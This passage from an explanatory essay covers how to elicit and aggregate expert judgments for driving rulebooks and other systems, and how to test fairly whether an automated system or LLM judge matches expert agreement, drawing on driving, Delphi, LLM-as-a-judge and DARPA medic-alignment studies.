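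A single expert with consistent priorities could also save time. If clearance outranks lane keeping and lane keeping outranks comfort, nobody needs to ask whether clearance outranks comfort. A standard sorting method could fully rank 200 rules with fewer than 1,350 questions.

This shortcut can fail with a panel. Suppose the first expert ranks clearance first, then lane keeping, then the speed limit. The second ranks lane keeping first, then the speed limit, then clearance. The third ranks the speed limit first, then clearance, then lane keeping. Two experts put clearance above lane keeping, two put lane keeping above the speed limit, and two put the speed limit above clearance, so majority voting produces a cycle. A rulebook containing all three results would have to give the rules equal rank, which none of the experts proposed.

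Censi and colleagues consider it settled only that human safety comes first, and leave every other priority between groups of rules open for discussion. They argue that regulators, not engineers, should decide the priorities that concern safety and liability, and should do so after a public debate.

### Do drivers share the experts' priorities?

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared an expert rulebook with the judgments of ordinary drivers. The researchers, most of them at the self-driving company Motional, simulated several ways of driving through each of 92 traffic scenarios and paired these drives to make 1,682 comparisons. For each pair, raters watched videos of both drives and picked the more reasonable one.

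The 65 raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave 40,560 answers, or about 24 per pair. To take part, they had to pass a test on easy pairs and report on a questionnaire that they had more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. The study did not require them to be professional drivers.

The researchers measured agreement on each pair as:

agreement = |votes for first video − votes for second video| / total votes

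Agreement runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote, as in Whiting and Watts's measure of consensus. If ten raters choose one video and four choose the other, the margin is 6 votes out of 14, so agreement is 0.43. Raters who tossed coins would average about 0.21 in groups of 14, because small groups usually don't split exactly in half.

| Agreement | Share choosing the more popular video | Pairs | Random forest correct | Rulebook plus decision tree correct |
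|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | 180 | 60.9% | 57.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 60–70% | 146 | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% | 325 | 75.7% | 72.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80–90% | 268 | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 90–100% | 763 | 93.3% | 86.8% |

More than 90 percent of raters chose the same video in 45 percent of the pairs. In another 39 percent, at least a fifth of raters chose the less popular video. The researchers picked scenarios that brought rules into conflict, so these figures don't describe everyday traffic. The simulations also left out bicycles, traffic lights and stop signs, and the videos did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something.

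Subject-matter experts, whose backgrounds the paper does not describe, wrote 14 driving rules and ranked them without seeing the raters' answers. They left four of the 91 pairs of rules unranked. The resulting rulebook could not compare 118 of the 1,682 pairs of drives. On the rest, it matched the correct answer 78.9 percent of the time. The median rater matched the correct answer 84.1 percent of the time.

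The "correct" drive is the one the raters preferred as a group, meaning the one that scored higher in a statistical model based on all their votes. The median rater's 84.1 percent therefore mostly reflects how divided the group was. If we take the midpoint of each agreement band in the table, a randomly chosen rater would have sided with the majority about 83 percent of the time.

Helou and colleagues also trained several models on the raters' preferences. The most accurate model they report in detail was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was correct on 82.3 percent of all pairs, ranging from 93.3 percent on the pairs where raters agreed most to 60.9 percent where they agreed least. Another panel could easily have reversed the answers to the pairs with least agreement, so the low accuracy there isn't necessarily due to a fault in the model.

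The rulebook's errors are more informative on the easiest pairs, those on which more than 90 percent of raters agreed. It got about 13 percent of these wrong, or about 100 pairs, even with a small decision tree to handle the comparisons it couldn't make. In those pairs the experts' rules conflicted with the view of nearly every driver, although unclear videos may explain some of the errors.

In one pair of drives, the car drove much too close to a vehicle on its right in one and strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the other. The experts had ranked driving on the correct side above keeping clear of vehicles on the right. In a strict order, any violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one, so the rulebook ranked the drive that came too close as the better one, but all 14 raters chose the drive that strayed onto the wrong side.

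These raters all agreed with each other. The experts might have chosen the same video if they had seen it, since people who rank two rules in the abstract may be thinking of serious violations of both. Similarly, some of the Swedish air traffic participants described their solutions one way but often did the opposite. Elicitation should therefore include concrete cases as well as questions about priorities. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-ranked rule that fall below a threshold learned from data.

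Other pairs revealed problems with the rules themselves. In one, all 14 raters rejected a drive that changed lanes to give more room to a pedestrian off the road, which suggested that the experts' clearance distance was too large. Raters' choices at a crosswalk showed that the experts had left out a rule about yielding to people crossing. The 14 rules also include nothing about making progress. If the car met the cyclist at the double yellow lines, it would stay behind the cyclist indefinitely, because following at a safe distance breaks none of the rules and passing breaks at least two.

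But a developer shouldn't simply replace the experts with the crowd. When the car had to hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, the random forest's answer was to hit the pedestrian, although 29 of 34 raters had chosen the vehicle. The rulebook gave the right answer because its first rule is to avoid hitting people.

### Asking several experts

A developer who wants rules from more than one expert can use the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. After each round, they see a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons, and can revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks in three rounds, to separate genuine disagreement from "artificial" disagreement, which comes from misunderstood definitions or hasty reasoning.

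Written reasons help show what experts' ratings mean. The survey asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, but none of its categories of harm covered AI systems. Several experts explained that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question rather than a judgment of how important the risk was, which the ratings alone would not have shown.

Delphi can also produce agreement without resolving the underlying disagreement. In *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, Schifano and Niederberger (2025) reviewed 287 studies, 81 percent of which defined consensus as a percentage of participants agreeing. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to move toward the group's opinion when they learned that over 75 percent already shared it. They also warn that some participants may agree with the majority just to finish the process.

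The rules also depend on how much agreement counts as consensus. The review *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* found definitions ranging from 20 to 100 percent agreement, though most studies required at least 60 percent. If 78 percent of experts rank clearance above lane keeping, that ranking becomes a rule under a 75 percent threshold but not under an 80 percent one. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* (2026) handled disagreement well by reporting statements that never reached consensus as areas of divergence instead of dropping them.

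Another approach is to give more weight to experts who have proved accurate. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a method that Roger Cooke and colleagues developed for estimating unknown quantities. For each quantity, each expert gives a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. Some questions are calibration questions, whose answers the analysts already know or will soon learn.

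An expert whose ranges are accurate should miss about one of ten calibration questions. Such an expert has a 0.07 probability of missing three or more, and a 0.002 probability of missing five or more. Analysts use a probability of this kind as the expert's accuracy score. They multiply it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and use the result to weight the expert's other answers. Experts below a cut-off get no weight.

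A developer who lets the most respected expert settle a factual dispute may be choosing the wrong person. Across 33 studies, 87 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05 and 233 scored below it. Colson and Cooke also cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other correlated with experience and publications, but not with accuracy.

Performance weighting doesn't work for pure judgments of reasonableness, because it needs checkable answers. As Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) explain, the calibration questions must come from the experts' own field and have true values that are known or become known later. A researcher could test how accurately deck officers estimate a ship's stopping distance, then give the accurate officers more weight on similar questions. But no measurement shows how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a small risk, and knowing stopping distances well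 doesn't give an officer the right answer.

Researchers could also ask officers what share of their colleagues would accept a maneuver, then check the estimates with a survey. This would show which officers understand opinion in their profession, but not whether that opinion is right.

Delphi doesn't need checkable answers, which makes it usable for value judgments, but it also has no way of showing that a consensus is mistaken. The same is true of the method that Shaw and Gaines, in *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, developed for finding out how experts differ before anyone writes rules. They distinguish four relationships between two experts' ideas:

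| | Same distinction | Different distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Same term** | Consensus | Conflict |
| **Different terms** | Correspondence | Contrast |

If two deck officers both say "early" but one means six miles and the other means two, they are in conflict. If one says "bold" and the other says "readily apparent" for the same kind of maneuver, they have correspondence. Treating the conflict over "early" as agreement would put a vague word into the rules, which is already a problem in the COLREGs.

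To find these relationships, the experts first agree on a list of examples. Each expert separately chooses scales for describing the examples, such as "local" to "global," and rates each one. They then exchange scales and rate the examples again without seeing each other's ratings. Two experts produce four sets of ratings, and five would produce 25, so the method takes a lot of work.

Shaw and Gaines compared geographers who specialized in mapping techniques. When one geographer rated examples on another's 12 scales, the two clearly agreed on four scales and clearly conflicted on five. One thought that probability mapping required a model and the other thought it did not, but they meant different things by "model."

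The method is less able to separate differences in meaning from differences in values. Two driving examiners might rate a pass over double yellow lines differently on a scale from "unreasonable" to "reasonable." The comparison would count this as a conflict over terminology, but the examiners might agree on what "reasonable" means and have different standards. Someone still has to ask them why their ratings differ to find out which explanation is right.

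Shaw and Gaines warn against forcing a false consensus. They recommend labeling each rule with the name of the expert who supplied it, and possibly keeping conflicting ideas as "other opinions." *Consensus Knowledge Acquisition* (Trice and Davis, 1989) instead describes a prototype that found and explained discrepancies between two experts' rules so that the experts could build a single set. Like adjudication, this works better when an expert has forgotten an exception than when the experts have different priorities.

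### Keeping disagreement as a range

A study of British truck driving preserved experts' disagreement in numerical form. In *Contextual Intelligent Decisions*, Mafeni Mase, Pekaslan and colleagues (2022) wanted to adjust drivers' risk scores for conditions the drivers couldn't control. They surveyed 20 truck drivers, 24 fleet managers, 26 road safety professionals and 23 researchers. This study did include people who drive for a living, with an average of nearly 23 years of experience, but they judged general factors rather than particular maneuvers.

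The 93 participants rated how 31 factors, such as rain and time pressure, affect driving, on a scale from 1 (strong negative effect) to 9 (strong positive effect). They could give a range instead of a single number. The researchers combined these ranges into fuzzy sets, which record how many people's ranges include each point on the scale. If three people answer 1–2, 1–3 and 2–4, all three ranges include 2, but only one includes 3.5. Further layers show where answers from different professions overlap.

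The professions often differed. Similarity is the overlap between two professions' fuzzy sets divided by their combined area, so 1 means identical sets and 0 means no overlap. Drivers and researchers scored below 0.5 on 18 of the 31 factors, and fleet managers and researchers scored below 0.5 on 30. Most drivers thought cameras pointed at them made their driving worse, while road safety professionals thought the cameras made it better.

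Groups can have low similarity scores without holding opposing views. If one group answers exactly 7 and another answers 5 to 9, their sets barely overlap even though both center on 7. The scores therefore reflect both differences of opinion and differences in how sure people were.

The fuzzy sets preserve the disagreement only until the software calculates a risk score. Mafeni Mase and colleagues then reduce each set to its average position. In one of their invented examples, high time pressure scores 2.45 and rain scores 3.78, which average about 3.11. They convert this to a multiplier of 0.764, which lowers a driver's risk score from 83.09 to 63.48. They chose the range of possible multipliers, 0.5 to 1.5, after trying several, so their judgment also affects the result.

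An average can also represent a view that nobody holds. If half the experts rate a factor at 2 and the other half at 8, the average is 5, or "no impact." A company could avoid this by calculating a separate risk score from each profession's answers. If a driver would keep their job under one profession's score and lose it under another's, a manager should know that before acting on the score.

### Should two rules stay unranked?

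Leaving two rules unranked avoids presenting one expert's preference as a settled standard. This works well in a test, where an examiner could accept either of the two paths that the obstacle rulebook leaves unranked.

However, a car can take only one path. Censi and colleagues expect developers to keep adding priorities until they have a complete order, so an engineer makes the choice that the experts left open. Helou and colleagues filled the gaps with a decision tree trained on the preferences of Mechanical Turk raters, so the raters made that choice. Either may be reasonable, but a developer shouldn't describe the resulting behavior as the experts' choice.

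It also matters whether the rules are unranked because the experts disagree, because they agree that either order is fine, or because nobody asked them. The rulebook in the driving study did not rank clearance on the left against clearance on the right. When raters compared two drives that traded one for the other, 11 of 14 chose the same drive, so the missing priority does not show that people had no preference.

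Forcing the rules into an order makes a car more predictable. It also makes mistakes easier to find, because the order gives definite answers that people can reject, as all 14 raters did when the car strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. But a strict order can turn a narrow majority among experts into a rule that applies even when the violation is trivial.

A shared standard should therefore rank rules only where experts agree after seeing concrete cases, and record why it leaves the others unranked. Manufacturers can then choose and publish an order for the unranked rules in their own cars. This is less suitable when their choice puts people outside the car at risk. Passengers may accept a manufacturer's preference about comfort, but cyclists have no say in how much clearance its cars give them.

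## When is it fair to say that a system matches expert judgment?

Saying that a system matches expert judgment could mean that it gives the majority's answer, that it agrees with individual experts as often as they agree with one another, that it stays within the range of their answers, or that nobody could tell its answers from an expert's. A system can meet some of these standards without meeting the others.

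In the earlier example, five experts agreed on 60 of 100 driving scenes and split three to two on the other 40. System A always sided with the majority, while System B sided with the minority on every contested scene.

| Possible meaning of "matches" | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the majority's answer | Yes, on all 100 scenes | No, only on 60 |
| Agrees with an expert as often as two experts agree (76%) | Yes, 84% | Yes, 76% |
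| Always gives an answer that some expert gave | Yes | Yes |
| Cannot be told apart from an expert | No | No |

On the 40 contested scenes, a typical expert would be in the minority about 16 times, while system A never is and system B always is, so an observer could tell either system from a typical expert. Yet A's developer could truthfully claim that the system matches expert judgment in three senses, and B's developer could do so in two.

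One unusual expert can make it very easy for a system to stay within the experts' range. Suppose five deck officers would turn when an approaching ship is 2, 3, 3, 3 and 8 miles away. Software that turns at 7 miles is within their range, but it differs from the officers by 3.6 miles on average, while the average difference between two officers is 2.4 miles.

It isn't always desirable for a system to be indistinguishable from an expert, since a system that made fewer mistakes than experts would fail that standard. The standard is also hard to test when people barely agree. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, replaced one human rater at a time with GPT-4o mini, an older language model, and checked whether agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, stayed within a set margin. The raters were ordinary film viewers in one test and Mechanical Turk workers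 judging the truth of political statements in the other.

The model passed on films, where alpha was 0.199 with or without it. It failed on political statements, even though alpha was slightly higher with it (0.100) than without it (0.098). Random labels also failed, but they came closer to passing. Their average p-value was 0.092, compared with 0.155 for the model, and a pass requires less than 0.05. Replacing one person made little difference whatever labels the replacement gave, because the group had 43 people who hardly agreed with each other, so we can learn little about the model from its failure.

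### Why an average is easier to match

Developers often compare a system with the average of several experts, then set the result beside the disagreement between two individual experts. This flatters the system. Suppose each expert's score for a case is its true quality plus an independent error with variance s². The system's errors are independent too, and have the same variance. When two experts score the same case, the variance of the difference between them is:

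s² + s² = 2s²

Averaging two experts halves the variance of their error, to s²/2. The variance of the difference between the system and that average is:

s² + s²/2 = 1.5s²

The system is as error-prone as each expert, but its typical distance from the average of two experts is 13 percent smaller than the distance between them. With n experts, the difference between the system and their average has variance s²(1 + 1/n), where s² is each expert's error variance. This approaches s² as the panel grows. A worse system can also benefit. If its error variance were 1.5s², it would typically be as close to the average of two experts as they are to each other.

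Averaging scores from more than one rater reduces noise. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), a blinded comparison of AI and human consultations, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.57 for one rater's overall score and 0.73 for the average of two.

The calculation depends on the errors being independent. If experts learned the same mistaken habit in training, it cancels out when researchers compare them with each other, but not when they are compared with a system that lacks it. The second comparison could then make the system look worse than it is. Whether or not the errors are independent, researchers can avoid the averaging problem by comparing the system with each expert separately. With three or more experts, they can also set one aside and compare both that expert and the system with the average of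 the others.

### A claim that rests on an average

For example, *MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside autonomous control, tested software that audits "skills," packages of instructions and code that AI agents use for medical research. Two experts with medical research backgrounds independently scored 75 skills from 0 to 100 and assigned each to one of four levels, from ready for release to rejected. The researchers averaged the two scores into a consensus score and set rules for choosing a consensus level when the experts differed.

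| | Expert and expert | Software and consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation (95% interval) | 0.300 (0.080–0.490) | 0.449 (0.250–0.610) |
| Standard deviation of the gaps in score | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| Same release level | 37.3% | 29.3% |
| Within one release level | 74.7% | 82.7% |
| Weighted kappa for release level | 0.270 | 0.215 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that the software disagreed with the consensus no more than the two experts disagreed with each other. They base this on the standard deviation of the gaps, which measures how much the gaps vary rather than how large they are. If the software had been off by exactly 30 points on every skill, the standard deviation would have been zero. Their other figures imply that the software's average gap was about 11.4 points, compared with 13.8 between the experts, so the conclusion holds for scores.

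Most of that advantage comes from averaging, though. The average squared gap was about 344 between the experts and 221 between the software and the consensus. A system as error-prone as the experts would have had a gap of about 258 from the consensus, so averaging accounts for roughly 70 percent of the difference. The rest of the difference may mean that the software's scores were slightly less noisy than an expert's, but 75 skills are too few to be confident of this. Averaging also raises the intraclass correlation, and an equally error-prone system would be expected to reach about 0.36 against the consensus, which is well inside the software's interval.

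The claim that the software matches expert judgment is weaker for release levels, which determine what happens to a skill. The experts chose the same level for 28 skills, while the software matched the consensus on 22. The software was within one level of the consensus more often, so whether it matches expert judgment depends on how much a one-level error matters.

Agreeing with these experts as well as they agree with each other is also a low standard. They had no practice session together, and "Expert 1" was two people, one of whom rated the first 45 skills and the other the remaining 30. They disagreed enough that 48 of the 75 skills needed adjudication.

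The overall figure also does not show a serious failure on the 15 academic writing skills. The intraclass correlation between the software and the consensus there was −0.567, meaning that the software tended to give low scores where the experts gave high ones. Hou and colleagues attribute this to criteria that penalized cautious wording and orderly paragraphs, which the experts considered good scientific writing. The claim that the software disagrees no more than an expert would is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing a writing tool.

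### Two automated raters

*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison. Google researchers built an automated rater to grade plans for analyzing data from wearable devices, and had ten data scientists with doctorates in computer science judge such plans against a detailed rubric. The automated rater agreed with a human on 82.4 percent of judgments, while humans agreed with each other on 82.2 percent. The researchers say the rater slightly exceeded agreement among humans.

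Both figures compare one rater with another, so neither benefits from averaging. The automated rater agreed with the human majority more often, 86.9 percent of the time, but comparing that number with the 82.2 percent would have exaggerated its advantage. The reported advantage of 0.2 points amounts to one judgment in 500, which supports the claim that the automated rater did about as well as a person on these judgments, but not that it did better.

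The average also combines questions of fact with questions of judgment. The data scientists agreed 95 percent of the time on whether a plan included a statistical test, but only 57 percent of the time on whether a test was necessary. They agreed 44 percent of the time on whether a plan should have considered how the data were distributed. An automated rater could reach the human average by doing well on questions of fact and poorly on questions of judgment. The researchers also dropped seven of the rubric's original 33 items. If people had disagreed about those items more than the rest, dropping them would have raised agreement without improving anyone's judgment.

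Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, propose checking that experts agree with each other before testing an automated judge against them. At Forum AI, which builds automated evaluations, experts first apply written standards independently and must reach a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67. If they fall short, senior experts look for unclear wording and revise the standards. The researchers then compare the automated judge's verdicts with the experts' labels, after a senior expert has settled any disagreements. The judge needs an F1 score above 0.70, where F1 combines the share of its positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.

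This order makes sense, because a judge can't reliably reproduce a standard that experts apply inconsistently. But passing both tests doesn't show that the judge agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other, because alpha and F1 are different scales. For example, in a trial on AI-written answers about the news, two experts who had not written the standards assessed about 160 answers for political neutrality. Their alpha was 0.72, and the judge's F1 was 0.86.

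By a rough calculation from the published figures, the two experts gave the same verdict on about 87 percent of answers, and the judge matched the final labels on 86 percent. But each expert matched the final labels more often than the judge did, on about 93 percent of answers on average, because the senior expert had to side with one of them whenever they split on a yes-or-no question. This comparison favors the experts, since they helped set the labels. An expert who had no part in the labeling would be a better benchmark.

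Goldfarb and colleagues also did not apply the threshold strictly. They report the judge's F1 of 0.79 on which way the non-neutral answers leaned, even though experts reached an alpha of only 0.65 on that question. They acknowledge that a single label per answer hides ambiguity that may be meaningful, and they plan to record that ambiguity in future.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test of whether a language model can replace human raters. It needs at least three people who judge the same cases, and the authors suggest 50 to 100 cases. It works as follows:

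1. The researcher sets one expert aside. For each case, the researcher finds the share of the remaining experts who agree with the system, and the share who agree with the expert set aside. For numerical scores, the test uses distance instead.
2. The researcher calculates how often the system did at least as well as that expert, and how often the expert did at least as well as the system. Ties count for both.
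3. A statistical test checks whether the system's share is greater than the expert's share minus an allowance, called epsilon.
4. The researcher repeats this for every expert and corrects for having run several tests.
5. The system passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Suppose three driving examiners judge 100 maneuvers. With one examiner set aside, the system agrees better with the other two on 20 maneuvers, that examiner agrees better with them on 25, and they tie on 55. The system did at least as well on 75 percent of maneuvers and the examiner on 80 percent. The system wins this comparison with an allowance of 0.2 but not with 0.1, because the sample is too small to rule out a deficit of 10 points. If the results are similar for all three examiners, the system can pass the test with the larger allowance despite doing slightly worse than each of them.

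Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, mainly because experts cost more to hire. This is reasonable for researchers who want to save money on labeling, but it is a poor default for safety testing because it would give a system the most leeway on the judgments that require the most expertise. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if researchers justify them, and recommend zero for testing whether a system outperforms people.

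The test avoids the averaging problem because it compares the system and the expert with the same remaining experts. It still favors majority opinion, because a system that always gives the majority's answer provably does at least as well as every expert on every case. Passing therefore doesn't show that a system reflects the range of expert opinion.

### When experts barely agree

Calderon and colleagues say that low agreement among experts usually makes the test harder to pass, because it is hard to show who agrees better with a group that is itself divided. But they also warn that a system may pass against weak raters, and a large allowance makes this easy.

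If three experts and a system all tossed coins to accept or reject 100 maneuvers, we could set one expert aside and compare that expert and the system with the other two. When the other two disagree, the system and the expert set aside each match one of them, so they tie. When the other two agree, the system and the expert set aside still tie half the time. On average, the system therefore does at least as well as the expert on 87.5 percent of maneuvers, and the same is true of the expert against the system. With an allowance of 0.2, the coin-tossing system would nearly always pass. With 0.1, it would pass nearly half the time, and nearly always if the experts judged 400 maneuvers instead of 100. The result would be correct, since the system's coin tosses are as good as an expert's, but it would not be evidence of good judgment.

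A pass can still be informative when the human annotators agree little with each other. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applied the test to 58 items from a study of the inner workings of language models. The three human annotators had an average kappa of only 0.29 with each other, and the model won against all three. Its average kappa with them was 0.44, so its judgments probably reflected something the annotators shared. Reporting the pass without the 0.29 would still be misleading.

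*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the test, sets a minimum level of agreement. It replaces one of three human answers on each case, chosen at random, with the system's answer, and checks that disagreement rises by no more than a set limit, which is 10 percent by default. The same people don't have to judge every case, so the method suits professionals who each have time for only a few.

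In simulations, a system that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but began to pass below that level. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. They also checked the test on photographs with known correct labels, where people were 94 percent accurate on average. Of the 45 combinations of model and prompting method they tried, nine were at least as accurate as people. Eight of those nine passed, and none of the other 36 did. People agreed closely on these photographs, so this is good evidence that the test works on clear cases, but weaker evidence that it works on cases where experts disagree.

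### What a sound claim must report

A developer should first say who the judges were, how many took part, how the researchers chose them and whether they had trained together. A system can look good because it was compared with poorly qualified judges. The developer should also say how the researchers selected the cases, how many they removed and why, and give results for each important type of case, because an overall average can hide a failure like the one on academic writing.

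The developer should measure agreement between experts using their independent judgments, made before any discussion or adjudication. Both this agreement and the agreement between the system and individual experts should be reported with the same statistic on the same cases.

Results on contested and clear cases need to be reported separately, because combining them can hide errors on the clear ones. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, examined a language task in which five people judged whether one sentence followed from another. Overall, agreement (alpha) was 0.70 among the people and 0.72 between their majority answer and the model's. On the 16 percent of items where people agreed least, it was 0.04 and 0.37. On the 58 percent where all five people agreed, it was 1.00 and 0.83. The model looked as good as a person overall partly because people agreed so little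 on the contested items.

The comparison on the clear items is somewhat unfair to the system, however. Those items were chosen because the five people agreed on them, which guaranteed the five a perfect score, and a sixth person would probably have disagreed on some. A fairer check would select items on which four people agree, then compare the fifth person and the system with those four.

Finally, the developer should give a confidence interval for the difference between system–expert and expert–expert agreement that accounts for the choice of both experts and cases. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small study may miss a large difference. The developer should decide before the test how much worse than an expert the system may be and still count as a match.

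For collision-avoidance software, a sound claim might read: "Nine serving deck officers from four companies independently judged 150 encounters. On average, two officers gave the same verdict on 81 percent of them, and the software agreed with an officer on 79 percent. The difference was −2 points (95 percent interval, −7 to 3), within the limit of −10 we had set in advance. On the 40 encounters where the officers disagreed, the software usually agreed with the majority. On two of the other 110, it chose a maneuver that every officer had rejected."

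## Should a system follow the typical expert or a particular one?

Comparing a system with a panel of experts shows how well it follows the profession as a whole. A developer could instead design a system to decide as one particular expert would, such as the captain of the ship it steers. The two designs would behave alike in clear cases but could often differ when experts disagree.

In 2022, DARPA started In the Moment, a research program on decisions where trusted people disagree and, according to DARPA, there is no right answer, such as which of two casualties a combat medic should treat first. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the call for proposals, points out that developers usually train and test software against answers that people agree on. Where people don't agree, users need some other reason to trust the software. The program tests whether users are more willing to delegate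 a hard decision to software that follows the same priorities they do.

DARPA gave two examples of how the military might use such software. Soldiers with little medical training could rely on software modeled on a group of highly experienced medics, whose judgment would become the standard for the whole force. In a field hospital, the software would follow the commander, whom the military would probably hold responsible for the software's decisions. The program therefore aimed to match a group in its first phase and a single person in its second.

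To match a group, the software had to match the largest cluster of similar experts rather than the group's average. DARPA expected the group to contain only three to five people. If three of five medics had similar priorities, the software would follow those three and ignore the other two. This avoids a compromise that no medic would choose, but it makes three people's priorities the standard for an army.

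### The analogy with medical imaging

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes the problem in radiology that the idea came from. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ or a tumor ends, so researchers have no single correct outline for judging an algorithm. Instead, they compare its outlines with the range that experts draw, and consider it comparable to a human if it stays within that range over many scans. Suppose five radiologists place the edge of a tumor 20, 21, 21, 22 and 24 millimeters from a landmark. An algorithm's answer of 22 would be within the range and 30 would be outside it, so researchers can judge the answer without deciding which radiologist is right.

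DARPA's In the Moment program applies the same test to priorities. Researchers measure how much weight each trusted medic gives to a given consideration, then compare the software's weight with theirs. DARPA wanted a score that is high where many experts cluster and low at the edges. This is better than only checking that the software falls within the experts' range, because one unusual expert can widen that range.

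The analogy is also weaker because a tumor has a real edge, even if the scan doesn't show it clearly. Radiologists' outlines scatter around that edge, so an outline near the middle is probably fairly accurate. Whether an injured attacker should wait behind an equally injured victim, however, is a question of values. Software that takes the middle position among medics is typical, but that is not evidence that it is right.

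DARPA also contrasted these decisions with driving, where developers can rely on signs and road rules that don't change. Fixed rules leave more driving decisions open than this contrast suggests, since the specialists who disagreed about passing the cyclist were all considering the same double yellow lines.

### From a medic's choices to a profile

The program describes people by their decision-maker attributes. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines these as whatever shapes an expert's difficult decisions apart from competence and expertise. There is no fixed list. The program's evaluation team used four in its main study, which it presented in McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*:

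| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation |
| Affiliation focus | How far a medic favors patients connected to the medic's own unit |
| Personal safety | How far a medic puts their own safety first when there is danger |
| Search or stay | How far a medic looks for more casualties instead of treating the current ones |

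Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, explain how one of the program's teams turned choices into a profile:

1. The researchers write scenario questions, called probes, that force a choice involving one attribute. In one probe, a medic sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. Medics who care most about the total number of lives saved tend to favor the casualty with better chances, and others favor the one in the most critical condition.
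2. The medic answers several probes, and each answer receives a score on the attribute.
3. The researchers smooth these scores into a probability distribution, which is the medic's profile for that attribute.
4. The software answers the same probes, which gives it a profile too.
5. The researchers calculate the distance between the two profiles.

A distribution keeps information that an average loses. For example, a medic who always compromises and a medic who swings between extremes can have the same average score. When the researchers used a single number as the target in an early internal test, alignment scores clustered between about 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for software decisions they had designed to be ideal matches for the target.

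The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the medic's distribution, Q is the software's and M is the average of the two, then

divergence = ½ × sum of P × log₂(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q × log₂(Q/M)

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example, suppose each answer shows low, medium or high merit focus.

| | Low | Medium | High | Divergence from medic |
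|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0 |
| System X | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.01 |
| System Y | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.37 |

For System Y, the average distribution M is 40, 20 and 40 percent. In the medic's half of the formula, the sum is 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.2) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.4) = 0.37. System Y's sum is the same because its distribution mirrors the medic's, so the divergence is also 0.37. System X is much closer to the medic.

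The medic and the software can make different decisions even when their divergence is small. If both favor the less blameworthy patient in seven of ten scenarios, their divergence is zero, but they could choose different patients in as many as six of the ten. DARPA's call for proposals asked for software that shows the same attributes in the same contexts, which also requires comparing the decisions case by case.

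Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per scenario, but they used about 12 per attribute in one study and six in the next. With six two-option probes, a medic with no leaning either way would favor the same side at least five times in 22 percent of cases, by chance alone. Smoothing the answers into a curve doesn't remove this uncertainty. Air traffic controllers sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions, so even an accurate profile may not predict what a medic will accept later.

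### Does alignment predict trust?

In the first substantial test, participants' trust in a decision-maker did not depend significantly on how well its profile matched theirs. The 32 participants included military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and civilian paramedics. Cohn and colleagues then added injury-severity scores to make the trade-offs clearer and showed participants the options each decision-maker had rejected.

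In the next study, alignment predicted trust for one attribute, the priority a person gives to saving as many lives as possible. It did not reliably predict trust for another, the priority given to patients likely to recover good function. When the team rescored the same data by comparing each person's answers with those of a larger calibration group, alignment predicted trust for both. The new scoring method may well be better, but a result that appears only after rescoring needs confirmation with new participants.

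McVay and colleagues ran a separate test with the four attributes in the table. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64. Of the 75, 52 were combat medics, and most of the others were emergency medical technicians, nurses or physician assistants. These judges were practitioners, unlike many of the "experts" in driving studies.

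Each participant answered attribute questions, then saw decisions from a system closely aligned with their answers, a misaligned one and a baseline with no alignment target. Alignment correlated with trust at 0.22 when the systems matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several. Both correlations were statistically significant, but squaring them shows that alignment accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust. The researchers picked the most and least aligned versions for each person, which should make the correlation stronger than it would be among systems that differed less.

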